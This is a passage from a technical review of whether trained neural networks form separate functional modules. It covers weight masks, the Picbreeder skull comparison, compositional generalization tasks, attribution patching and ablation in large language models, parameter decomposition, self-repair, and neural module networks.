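The masks can detect sharing where it exists. When Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, the two masks overlapped almost completely in those layers. Ordinary training may create more duplication than two separate adders. When the researchers removed the hidden weights selected by one sum's mask but left the input and output layers intact, networks still reached about 90% accuracy on that sum, which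 suggests that they contained several partial solutions.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network must put c and d into the same format as a and b, then send each sum to its own output. In a standard network the same weights both move data and transform it, and training rarely finds weights that only move it. The task also differs from the routing tasks of Saxe and colleagues, in which training favored shared pathways. In those tasks each group of inputs had to reach many groups of outputs, while here each pair of numbers has only one destination.

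Spare capacity also affects how much networks share weights. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different order for each of 11 tasks. A new first layer for each task could undo the scrambling, so all later layers could stay the same. Even so, the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. Networks that were too small for their task also shared more. This makes it risky to extend the finding to large language models, which have many more weights but also far more to store.

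Training can find a single rule within one function. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, discusses a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that learns addition with remainders from a fraction of all pairs of numbers. It first memorizes the training pairs and fails on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100%. Its weights then contain one algorithm, which adds numbers by combining rotations and works for every pair. Without weight decay, the network keeps its memorized answers. Freeborn concludes that fragmentation is the default and unification needs both a pressure towards simplicity and a task with a simple rule to find. But all the numbers in this example arrive at the same inputs, so the routing problem of double addition does not arise.

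### Commands in new combinations

A network that reuses its parts should be able to follow a new combination of familiar words. The SCAN data set tests this with commands such as "jump twice", which the network translates into a sequence of actions (JUMP JUMP). In the "add jump" version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in many combinations, and the test commands combine "jump" with other words. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the original recurrent networks scored about 1.2% on this test, although standard networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample.

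A network that fails in this way may have learned a general rule for "twice" but not that "jump" is a verb like the others, or it may have no general rule at all. To tell these apart, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of commands, including combinations with "jump". They then froze the weights and learned a mask using only the "add jump" training data. If one set of weights handled "twice" for every verb, the mask would have to keep it, and "jump twice" would still work. Instead, accuracy on the held-out combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations. They also found that masks trained on easy school mathematics problems failed on harder ones that follow the same rules.

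The test is strict, however, because the penalty removes every weight not needed for the mask's training data. Recognizing when to output JUMP may take more weights for many sentences than for one, even if the network handles "twice" by a rule. The masked networks did considerably better on the new combinations than networks trained only on the restricted data, so the masks kept something general.

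### One skull, two networks

The ideal parts for arithmetic are only theoretical. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a trained network with an orderly one that computes the same function. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running a network on every pixel produces the only picture it can draw, which therefore shows its output for every possible input. A hidden unit's activations across all pixels also form a picture, so a person can see what each unit computes.

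The orderly networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish their results and continue from those of others, and nobody set an overall target for the site. The networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Their units used various activation functions, including sine waves, which produce repeating patterns, and Gaussian curves, which produce symmetry because they have the same value at x and −x. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) had already found that these networks were more modular and hierarchical than chance would predict. Images with better organized networks also tended to have more published descendants.

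One Picbreeder image shows a nearly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network that generates it as a dense, layered one that computes exactly the same function. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture, which it did almost perfectly.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate hidden units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the hidden units show irregular patches and fine stripes that hardly resemble a skull, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

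Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight gradually and redrew the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull network distort the skull and break its symmetry, and in the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem. The printed sweeps were chosen to show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues have published the complete set.

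They call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one part could do, such as drawing the left and right halves of the skull, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too. The skull example proves that a network can give the right output for every input and still be disorderly inside, but not how often this happens.

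### Whether a change of basis would reveal order

The copy might be better organized than it seems, because a rotation can hide orderly functions when units are viewed one at a time. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they redrew each layer in terms of its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. The pictures became slightly more orderly but remained far less so than Picbreeder's. In the other, they moved a whole column of a weight matrix along a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight in a randomly rotated layer. The Picbreeder image still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained network's image still lost its structure. Networks that used only ReLUs were also disorderly, so the unusual activation functions do not explain the result.

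The random sweeps are a good test for symmetry. If every unit in a layer produces a symmetric picture, so does every weighted sum of units, under any rotation. The sweeps are a weaker test for separation. Even if some rotation of the copy put the mouth in one coordinate and the eyes in another, a random direction would mix the two, and a sweep along it would alter both. Principal components may also miss the right rotation, because the directions of greatest variance do not always separate functions. Saha and colleagues search directly for a separating map and then check it by ablation, which would be a stronger test of the skull. The reply therefore gives good evidence that the copy is fractured, but less complete evidence that it is entangled.

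### From the skull to larger models

The two skull networks differ in more than the use of gradient descent. The copy had to match a single fixed picture, and its training never involved moving the mouth. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated images for many generations, which favoured networks whose mutations produced coherent changes. People also like symmetry, which appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything like a face. The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, while the copy started at full size. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced much larger networks than the originals. They take this as a hint that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

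Human selectors may not be essential. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder but replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which process images and text. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull from this process changed smoothly when the researchers perturbed its network, and that it was less fractured than one fitted directly by gradient descent. The models had learned from material made by people, though, so human taste may still have played a part.

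Another limit is the amount of data. A network that draws only one skull has no other examples from which to learn that skulls are generally symmetric. Kumar and colleagues have suggested, but not run, an experiment that would train networks on two skulls, then four, then vastly more, to see whether the representation becomes unified at some point.

Kumar and colleagues have little evidence from language models. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. These answers are evidence of how the models behave, not of their internal parts, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could mean either that the model now has one way of counting or that its training covered more cases. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) takes up the hypothesis by learning an additional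 loss that encourages regular patterns in the hidden units.

### Separated inputs that mix again

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network avoids entanglement when its input variables are already separate. Their network receives two coordinates, x and y, on separate units and draws an N × N image with a blurred dot at that position. The training data left out all images with a dot in a central square. Every value of x and every value of y still occurred, but many combinations did not.

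The networks largely failed inside the square. When given coordinates for a dot there, they typically drew several dots, some with the right x and others with the right y. They were superimposing images from training instead of combining the coordinates. Several ways of encoding the inputs gave much the same result.

Liang and colleagues traced the mixing through the layers by measuring how the activations change when x or y changes slightly. If g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of these two changes and g_xy is their inner product, the factorization score is

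1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy).

The score equals 1 if the changes are perpendicular and 0.5, its minimum, if they are identical. It declined with depth, and x and y also became harder to read out with a linear map. Some mixing is unavoidable, because a pixel should light up only if both coordinates match. But these networks combined the coordinates in a way that worked only near positions they had been trained on.

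Even with the square missing, the data contain all combinations of extreme values, and under this condition the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues favours separate units. But even when the variables are encoded separately, later layers may combine them incorrectly.

Two changes helped. One gave each value of x and y its own image-sized filter, with a penalty that kept the filters simple. The other added stripes to the training data, vertical for values of x and horizontal for values of y. After training on stripes alone, the network drew crossed stripes at new positions, and adding a few dots elsewhere in the image taught it to draw dots at those positions too. The amount of data needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³ with dots alone, but in proportion to N with stripes. With both changes, the network learns each coordinate as a pattern in the image, not only as an abstract number.

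Liang and colleagues call their task a toy and do not claim that these remedies will work in transformers or diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. Later steps also do not always undo a separation. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026), a recurrent network that gathered evidence over time kept its variables separate to the end when all its weights were trained, but entangled them along the way when only the input and output weights were trained.

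### Generalization through scale

The failures on SCAN and in the dot task involved modest networks and deliberate gaps in the data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether standard networks would do better with more of everything. Their tasks come from a known set of M modules. Each module is a weight matrix Θₖ, and a task combines at most K of them, with strengths zₖ between 0.5 and 1, into a small network

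f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx),

where the output matrix Ω is the same for all tasks. With M = 16, K = 3 and six possible strengths, 120,960 tasks use exactly three modules. An ordinary densely connected network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce f(x). The test uses tasks that were absent from training.

With enough training tasks, the networks succeeded on held-out tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, even though extra units would make it easier to memorize the training tasks. For M = 16 and K = 3, the networks explained 95 to 100% of the variance on the held-out tasks. They did about as well whether the description was the list of strengths, a sentence or a few worked examples, although some formats needed a larger network.

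Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can approximate all the tasks to within an error ε using a number of units that grows only as 1/√ε + M. Memorizing every combination would take a number of units that grows exponentially with K. This difference may be why larger task families favour the general solution, but the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

Success depends on which combinations the training data include. Every module must appear, and no group of modules may appear only with each other. If modules 1 to 8 never occurred together with modules 9 to 16, several different sets of modules would fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the data would identify the right set. Modules that appeared only rarely also lowered accuracy, whereas a few very common ones did no harm. By this standard the "add jump" test is extreme, since "jump"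 never occurs with another word. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports results consistent with this. On the small SCAN data set, larger models tended to overfit and generalize worse, but this tendency weakened as the number of example verbs increased.

Redhardt and colleagues tested what the successful networks had learned by trying to recover the strengths zₖ from a hidden layer with a linear map. On held-out tasks, the map explained 90 to 99% of the variance in the strengths, and across networks this percentage correlated with the ability to generalize. Some networks received the strengths directly and still failed on new tasks. Their deeper layers had lost this information, much as the coordinates became harder to read out in the networks of Liang and colleagues.

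A linear readout shows that a network encodes which modules a task needs, but not that a separate part of the network carries out each module's computation. Redhardt and colleagues did not test for such separate parts by ablation, so a network could pass all their tests and still be as hard to edit as the copied skull. Their results do rule out the claim that a densely connected network must be built from modules before it can recombine what it has learned.

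Nobody has a complete list of the modules behind real text or photographs, so engineers of large models cannot check whether the training data cover them. Redhardt and colleagues cite many studies in which a performance gap between familiar and new combinations persisted as models grew. They also found that four image generators were better at composing scenes whose elements a linear map could recover from the hidden activations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that a greater variety of combinations improves generalization in vision models, while more data alone does not. Two widely used pretrained models, CLIP and DINO, only partly had the required structure.

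## Looking for separate functions inside large trained networks

Nobody can write down the ideal parts of a language model in advance, so researchers divide the trained network by some rule and check whether the pieces perform separate functions. They have divided up units, directions in activation space, and weights, and the degree of separation they find depends heavily on which of these they divide up.

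### Clustering the weight graph

The earliest methods used only the wiring. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges are weights. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) grouped units that had similar connections to the neighbouring layers. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups with a low normalized cut,

Σₖ (total weight of the edges leaving group k) / (total weight of the edges attached to group k),

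where every weight counts by its absolute value. The cut is low when most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. Many trained networks divided more cleanly than copies of themselves with shuffled weights.

Groups with few connections between them do not necessarily have separate functions, as Béna and Goodman showed with their two-group networks. Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore deleted the groups that clustering found and compared the damage with that from deleting random groups of the same size. For many of the groups, the damage was greater. But clustering does not identify what a group does, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Later work mostly starts with a function and looks for the parts of the network that perform it.

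### Units that matter to a task

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) began with 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They took this division from neuroscience, where each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain. They studied six open language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

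Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and need different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". To find out how much the answer depends on one unit, a researcher could run the first prompt while giving that unit the activation it has on the second. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units in their feedforward layers, so doing this for every unit would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

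attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂M/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the activations of unit i on the original and the alternative prompt, and M measures how strongly the model favors the original answer over the alternative. A unit scores highly only if its activation changes from one prompt to the other and that change affects M through the later layers.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of units with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of equal size with an index of 12.9% share about 23% of their members. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone gave four groups that largely matched the four domains.

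They then tested the units by ablation. For every ordered pair of tasks, they ran the model on the second task but replaced the activations of the first task's top units with those from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains. This pattern held in all six models.

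The drops varied widely between domains. Language units were the most selective. Replacing them lowered performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point in the remaining domains. For social reasoning units, the drops were 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning heavily influences the average because it had a within-domain drop of 32 points and accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic in slightly different formats. If every domain had equal weight, the average within-domain drop would be about 19 points.

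Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tried four measures of how similar the prompts are, and none of them recovered the four domains as well as the overlap between units did. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for each measure. But the coefficient was 0.14 when they controlled for similarity between sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures, so similar meaning may explain a good part of the pattern.

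Their other control repeats the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks, mostly because it ranks the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times as high as across them, but nearly all of this came from language. Without the language tasks, the ratio was 1.6 and barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to do the tasks and does not come from the data sets or the method. The control is good evidence that the separation is not purely an artefact of the prompts. But it cannot show that ability is the cause, because GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models and was trained differently.

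### What the top 0.1% leaves out

How separate the domains look depends on the threshold. The table shows results for four thresholds. The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the drops in accuracy are for one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Units selected per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Drop within domains (points) | Drop across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
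| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Within-domain figures are significantly higher than cross-domain ones in every row, but as the sets grow, the ratio between them falls from about 5 to 1.4 for overlap and from about 13 to 2.6 for accuracy drops. Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out. But chance explains only part of the change, since two random sets, each with 5% of the units, would have a Jaccard index of about 2.6%. The most influential units are fairly specialized, and several domains share a much larger population of less influential ones.

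The scores also cover only feedforward units at the last position of the prompt. They leave out those units' activity at earlier positions and the attention heads, which move information between positions.

The ablation method also affects the size of the drop. Swapping in an activation from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the units in Qwen2.5-32B to their average activation, the within-domain drop shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Within-domain drops still exceeded cross-domain ones, but since the model lost only 1.8 points without its top physical-reasoning units, its physical reasoning evidently isn't confined to them.

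### Overlap before training

If learning produces shared units, an untrained network should not have them. To test this, Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and ran attribution patching at every step on 14 tasks modelled on those of Han and colleagues.

The clearest overlap was between two grammar tasks in which "this" or "these" must agree with a noun. The noun has a regular plural (hats) in one task and an irregular plural (axes) in the other. Before training, when all the weights were random, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top units. Li and Li used the top 1% of units and divided the overlap by the size of one set, so this figure corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 8%. It is 3.6 times their baseline of 4.2%, which is the overlap with a third version of the task that puts an adjective before the noun.

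A random network has not learned grammar, but it gives similar activations for similar prompts because they pass through the same weights. About 40% of the top units for the two tasks were in the first layer. Overlap between tasks is therefore weak evidence of a learned module. Finding more overlap than in an untrained copy of the same network would be better evidence, but Han and colleagues compared their models with a weaker trained model, not with untrained copies.

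Training greatly increased the overlap between the two grammar tasks, which jumped around step 19 and again at step 80, ending between 53% and 61%. Physical-reasoning tasks, which the model was not learning, overlapped with each other hardly more than with tasks from other domains. This agrees with the GPT-2 control. The units in the shared set also kept changing, so a stable overlap can hide changes in which units are shared. The same 165 units were in the set at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered or left it at least three times.

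The title overstates this evidence. The early overlap was measured for one pair of closely matched tasks in one small model, and the multiple of 3.6 depends on the choice of baseline. Li and Li also measured overlap, not the effects of ablation. An untrained model cannot serve as a baseline for ablation because it has no skill to lose. Their result therefore casts more doubt on Han and colleagues' overlap figures than on their ablation figures.

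### Separating directions instead of units

Selecting units can miss functions that become separate only after the network's activity space is rotated. Saha and colleagues looked for such functions in recurrent networks of 256 units that had each learned 11 simple tasks. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, have no computation in common.

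Networks with the softplus activation function, a smooth version of the ReLU, kept these tasks in largely different units, with a double dissociation index of 0.59. In networks with tanh, the index for units was 0.00. A learned reassignment of the units to the two tasks raised it only to 0.08, but a rotation raised it to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47, which matches the best result over all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching that Saha and colleagues tried. The difference between softplus and tanh fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which separate units are efficient because activations cannot be negative. Softplus never returns a negative number, while tanh often does. However, the theory also requires a penalty on activity.

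A second set of networks received moving coloured dots as input and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a signal. In these networks, even rotation failed to produce a double dissociation. Only a general linear map produced one, with an index of about 0.26. Single directions were of little use here. A direction can carry information about a variable without the network depending on that direction. For example, one direction explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

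A flexible map might manufacture separation, and Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways:

- They replaced each learned map for the motion and colour task with random maps that stretch space by the same amounts in different directions. The index fell from 0.26 to 0.001.
- They shuffled the correct answers and learned the maps again, which gave 0.01.
- They tried to separate tasks that ought to share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best index over all settings was 0.05.

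These controls make it unlikely that the method creates double dissociations out of nothing, at least in small recurrent networks with known tasks.

Saha and colleagues used photographs repainted in many artistic styles to learn one subspace for content and another for style in large pretrained image models. In one model, the images closest to a given image in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as those closest to it in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with a reordering of units. Language models showed a similar progression for grammar and meaning, but style remained hard to separate in ResNet image models. With random labels, the ratios stayed near 1.

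Retrieval shows how a model arranges information, but the motion direction is a reason not to infer from this what the model needs. In the abstract, Saha and colleagues describe dissociation "under subspace ablation" for these models too, but the tests in the paper are mainly retrieval tests, and they name behavioural tests as the natural next step. Some of the learned maps for images also had condition numbers around 10,000, compared with 2.6 for the map that separated a sum from a product.

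### Dividing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition studies a network's weights because they perform the computation, while activations hold its results. It tries to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, few of which are necessary for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version, which defines a network's mechanisms as the set of pieces that, on average over the data, gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists the conditions more concretely: the pieces add up to the original weights, as few as possible are necessary on any input, and each is as simple as possible.

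In the first version every piece was as large as the whole network, which made the method very expensive. The stochastic version uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix W as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each piece reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes its result along another, u_c. The network that computes (2a, 3b) with a rotated hidden layer is a good test case. Its hidden units carry (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, so removing either unit ruins both outputs. But its first weight matrix is the sum of two pieces. One reads a and adds a/√2 to both units, while the other reads b, subtracts b/√2 from the first unit and adds it to the second. Removing the first piece leaves the output (0, 3b), exactly as if the network had separate units.

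This split can be found only if a or b is sometimes zero in the data. When b is zero, the second piece does nothing, so the network needs only the first. If a and b were never zero, every division into two pieces would need both pieces on every input, and there would be no reason to prefer this one.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a full language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Alongside the pieces they train a second network that gives each piece c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every word of the input. Training then repeats the following steps:

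1. Multiply each piece by a number between g_c and 1, so that a piece with importance 1 stays whole and a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
2. Choose these numbers at random in some runs. In others, use gradient ascent to find the numbers that do the most damage.
3. Adjust the pieces and their importances so that the model's predictions change as little as possible, while penalties push the importances towards zero and discourage pieces that many inputs need.

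The main addition to the stochastic version is the deliberately damaging choice in the second step. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this choice seemed important for identifying the pieces that really contribute to an output, and that its importance casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. The penalty on frequent use is also new. Without it, one piece could combine two unrelated computations, one for strongly positive inputs and one for strongly negative ones.

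This produced about 10,000 active pieces. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) mattered for any one word. Most responded to recognizable kinds of text. In the attention layers, a single piece usually spanned several heads, so the heads that engineers designed were not separate functional units. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to manually edit the part of the model that predicts words for emotions.

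The pieces do not fully account for the model. When only the ones marked as important remained, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. Deliberately damaging the supposedly unimportant pieces also had a large effect if the search for harmful changes ran long enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but they leave open how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

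Results from larger models raise further doubts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B with eight billion parameters. They showed another language model four text examples that activate a piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judging model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, and 20% and 22% of the time for the two larger models.

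Cao and colleagues' own method reached 57 to 68%. It requires the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, while the older method uses the model's final predictions, and it ties each piece to a feature in the activations. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the older method. This does not prove that the older method fails at scale, because Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on isolated matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues had tuned it for a whole model. The new method also drops the requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, so it gives less evidence that the pieces are independent.

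### How to group the pieces

A piece that reads one direction and writes another is usually too small to count as a module. A function like closing an open bracket takes many pieces across several layers, and someone has to decide which pieces belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a clustering method for this but rarely used it, because they found most pieces interpretable on their own.

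Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten ways of measuring whether two pieces of a network belong together. Coactivation groups pieces that tend to be important on the same inputs, and Fisher similarity groups pieces that affect the output in similar ways. Mayner had expected Fisher similarity to do best. On 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, though, coactivation scored 0.99 for recovering the right groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while Fisher similarity scored −0.01. On another 27 cases with planted groups, Fisher similarity scored 0.36 and coactivation scored zero, so apparently no single measure works everywhere.

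The 67-million-parameter model has no known groups to recover, so Mayner compared how much of the model's behaviour the clusters preserve. Coactivation again did best. On the text "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", its clusters alone restored almost all of the model's preference for "her", while those from two gradient-based measures restored almost none. But removing the coactivation clusters also disturbed predictions on unrelated text much more, which is a serious drawback for a double dissociation. Clusters that contain everything required for one behaviour will tend to include parts required for others, and coactivation in particular will merge two distinct functions if they always occur together.

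### Self-repair after ablation

All these tests infer a part's function from what happens without it, and some networks partly compensate for the missing part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an example in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", mainly through a few attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying.

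In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers, even in a model that had no parts removed during training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found it in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied between prompts. Some of it is a by-product of normalization, in which a model rescales its activations to a standard size before making a prediction. Removing one contribution makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the rest.

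A formula with two interchangeable parts shows how the tests can go wrong. Suppose y = min(1, a + b), and on some input a and b are both 1. Removing either one leaves y at 1, so each part looks useless when tested alone, although removing both reduces y to 0. Since a + b is already above the limit of 1, a small change in either part also has no effect on y. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution patching would give both parts a score of zero.

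Self-repair affects how to interpret the results of Han and colleagues. A unit with a good backup may never reach the top 0.1%, and a small drop in accuracy across domains can mean either that a task does not use the removed units or that other units compensated for them. Self-repair might also partly explain why ablation with plausible wrong signals did far more damage than ablation with average ones. A backup can compensate when a signal disappears, but may not when a plausible wrong signal replaces it.

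Cao and colleagues found the same circuit for names when they decomposed all the weight matrices of GPT-2 small. Removing one pair of pieces largely suppressed an attention head's response to the repeated name. Because of the backup heads, the effect on this one head is not enough to determine how much the model's answer would change.

Removing parts in combination partly solves this problem. In the example with the limit, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues would have to mark at least one of the two parts as important, because otherwise both could be removed together. It also handles the opposite case, where two parts cancel each other, so removing both is harmless but removing only one is not. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional part, so a search can cover only a small fraction of them. Because self-repair most often hides a real dependence, a large, selective loss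 of function is more informative than the absence of one.

### Separate domains with mixed contents

Han and colleagues measured a drop of 25.9 points within domains but only 2.5 points across them, which is evidence that the domains are separate. The larger drop also means that removing the top units for one task harms other tasks in the same domain. Some of this harm may come from reuse, as when addition and solving equations depend on the same arithmetic, and some from entanglement, in which unrelated computations happen to occupy the same units. Measuring overlap and ablation between whole tasks cannot distinguish reuse from entanglement.

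Han and colleagues suggest that domains separate because a model often uses several at once. Predicting the end of a detective novel can take grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives, and these would interfere if they used the same units. They did not test this explanation, but it agrees with the theory of superposition, in which overlapping features interfere most when they occur together. Two facts from the same domain, such as how glass breaks and how wax melts, may seldom be needed in the same sentence, so the same units can store both with little interference.

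A layer of 4,000 units could give each of four domains its own 1,000 units, which store 5,000 features. Removing one domain's units would destroy that domain and spare the other three, so any two domains would have a double dissociation index near 1. Within a domain, however, 5,000 features share 1,000 units, so removing the units that carry one feature would damage others. An engineer could switch off physical reasoning, but deleting the units that store the fact that glass breaks would also affect what the network stores about wax.

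## Modules chosen by a learned router

When two facts share units, deleting one can damage the other. Engineers can try to prevent this by dividing a network into modules before training and adding a router, a component that decides which modules process a given input. The modules and the router then have to learn at the same time, which can go wrong in three ways. The router may connect the modules in the wrong order, send nearly every input to a few of them (module collapse), or use them all equally while each does a little of every job. A network can avoid one of these failures and still have another.

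### From a question to a layout

The best-known early design leaves the routing to grammar. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015), a program assembles a new network for every question about an image, using five types of module:

- Attend takes the image and returns a heat map of where something is, such as red things.
- Re-attend changes a heat map, for instance by shifting it upwards for "above".
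- Combine merges two heat maps, for instance by keeping only their overlap.
- Classify takes the image and a heat map and returns a label, such as a colour.
- Measure takes a heat map alone and returns an answer such as "yes" or a number.

Each type of module has separate weights for each word, so there is one attend module for "red" and another for "circle". A standard parser works out the grammar of the question, and fixed rules turn the result into a layout. Words that depend on nothing else become attend modules. Words that act on others become re-attend or combine modules, depending on how many inputs they have. The last module is measure for a yes-or-no question and classify for any other. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two attend modules find the red shapes and the circles, and a re-attend module shifts the circle map upwards. A combine module then keeps the overlap between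 the shifted map and the red map, and a measure module checks whether anything is left.

Andreas and colleagues train all the modules together using only images, questions and answers, without programming the "red" module to find red things. But that module appears in many questions, combined with different modules, and finding red things is the one function that helps in all of them. The layout thus encourages both specialization and reuse.

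On 244 questions about coloured shapes, the module networks answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a monolithic network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. They scored 89.7% on questions that needed six modules even when trained only on questions that needed fewer. On questions about photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of an LSTM baseline. Adding an LSTM that read the whole question raised the score to 54.8%, about a point above the best earlier system. Most questions about photographs needed only one or two steps, and the parser often failed on the complicated ones. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to a question about whether people are likely.

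### The wrong layout

A learned router could replace the parser. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the layout from the question. On CLEVR, a data set of compositional questions about images, it made almost 50% fewer errors than the best attention-based models. But Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) point out in *Systematic Generalization* that the layout predictor first needed several thousand correct layouts to learn from. They tested how much the layout matters and whether training can find the right one without such examples.

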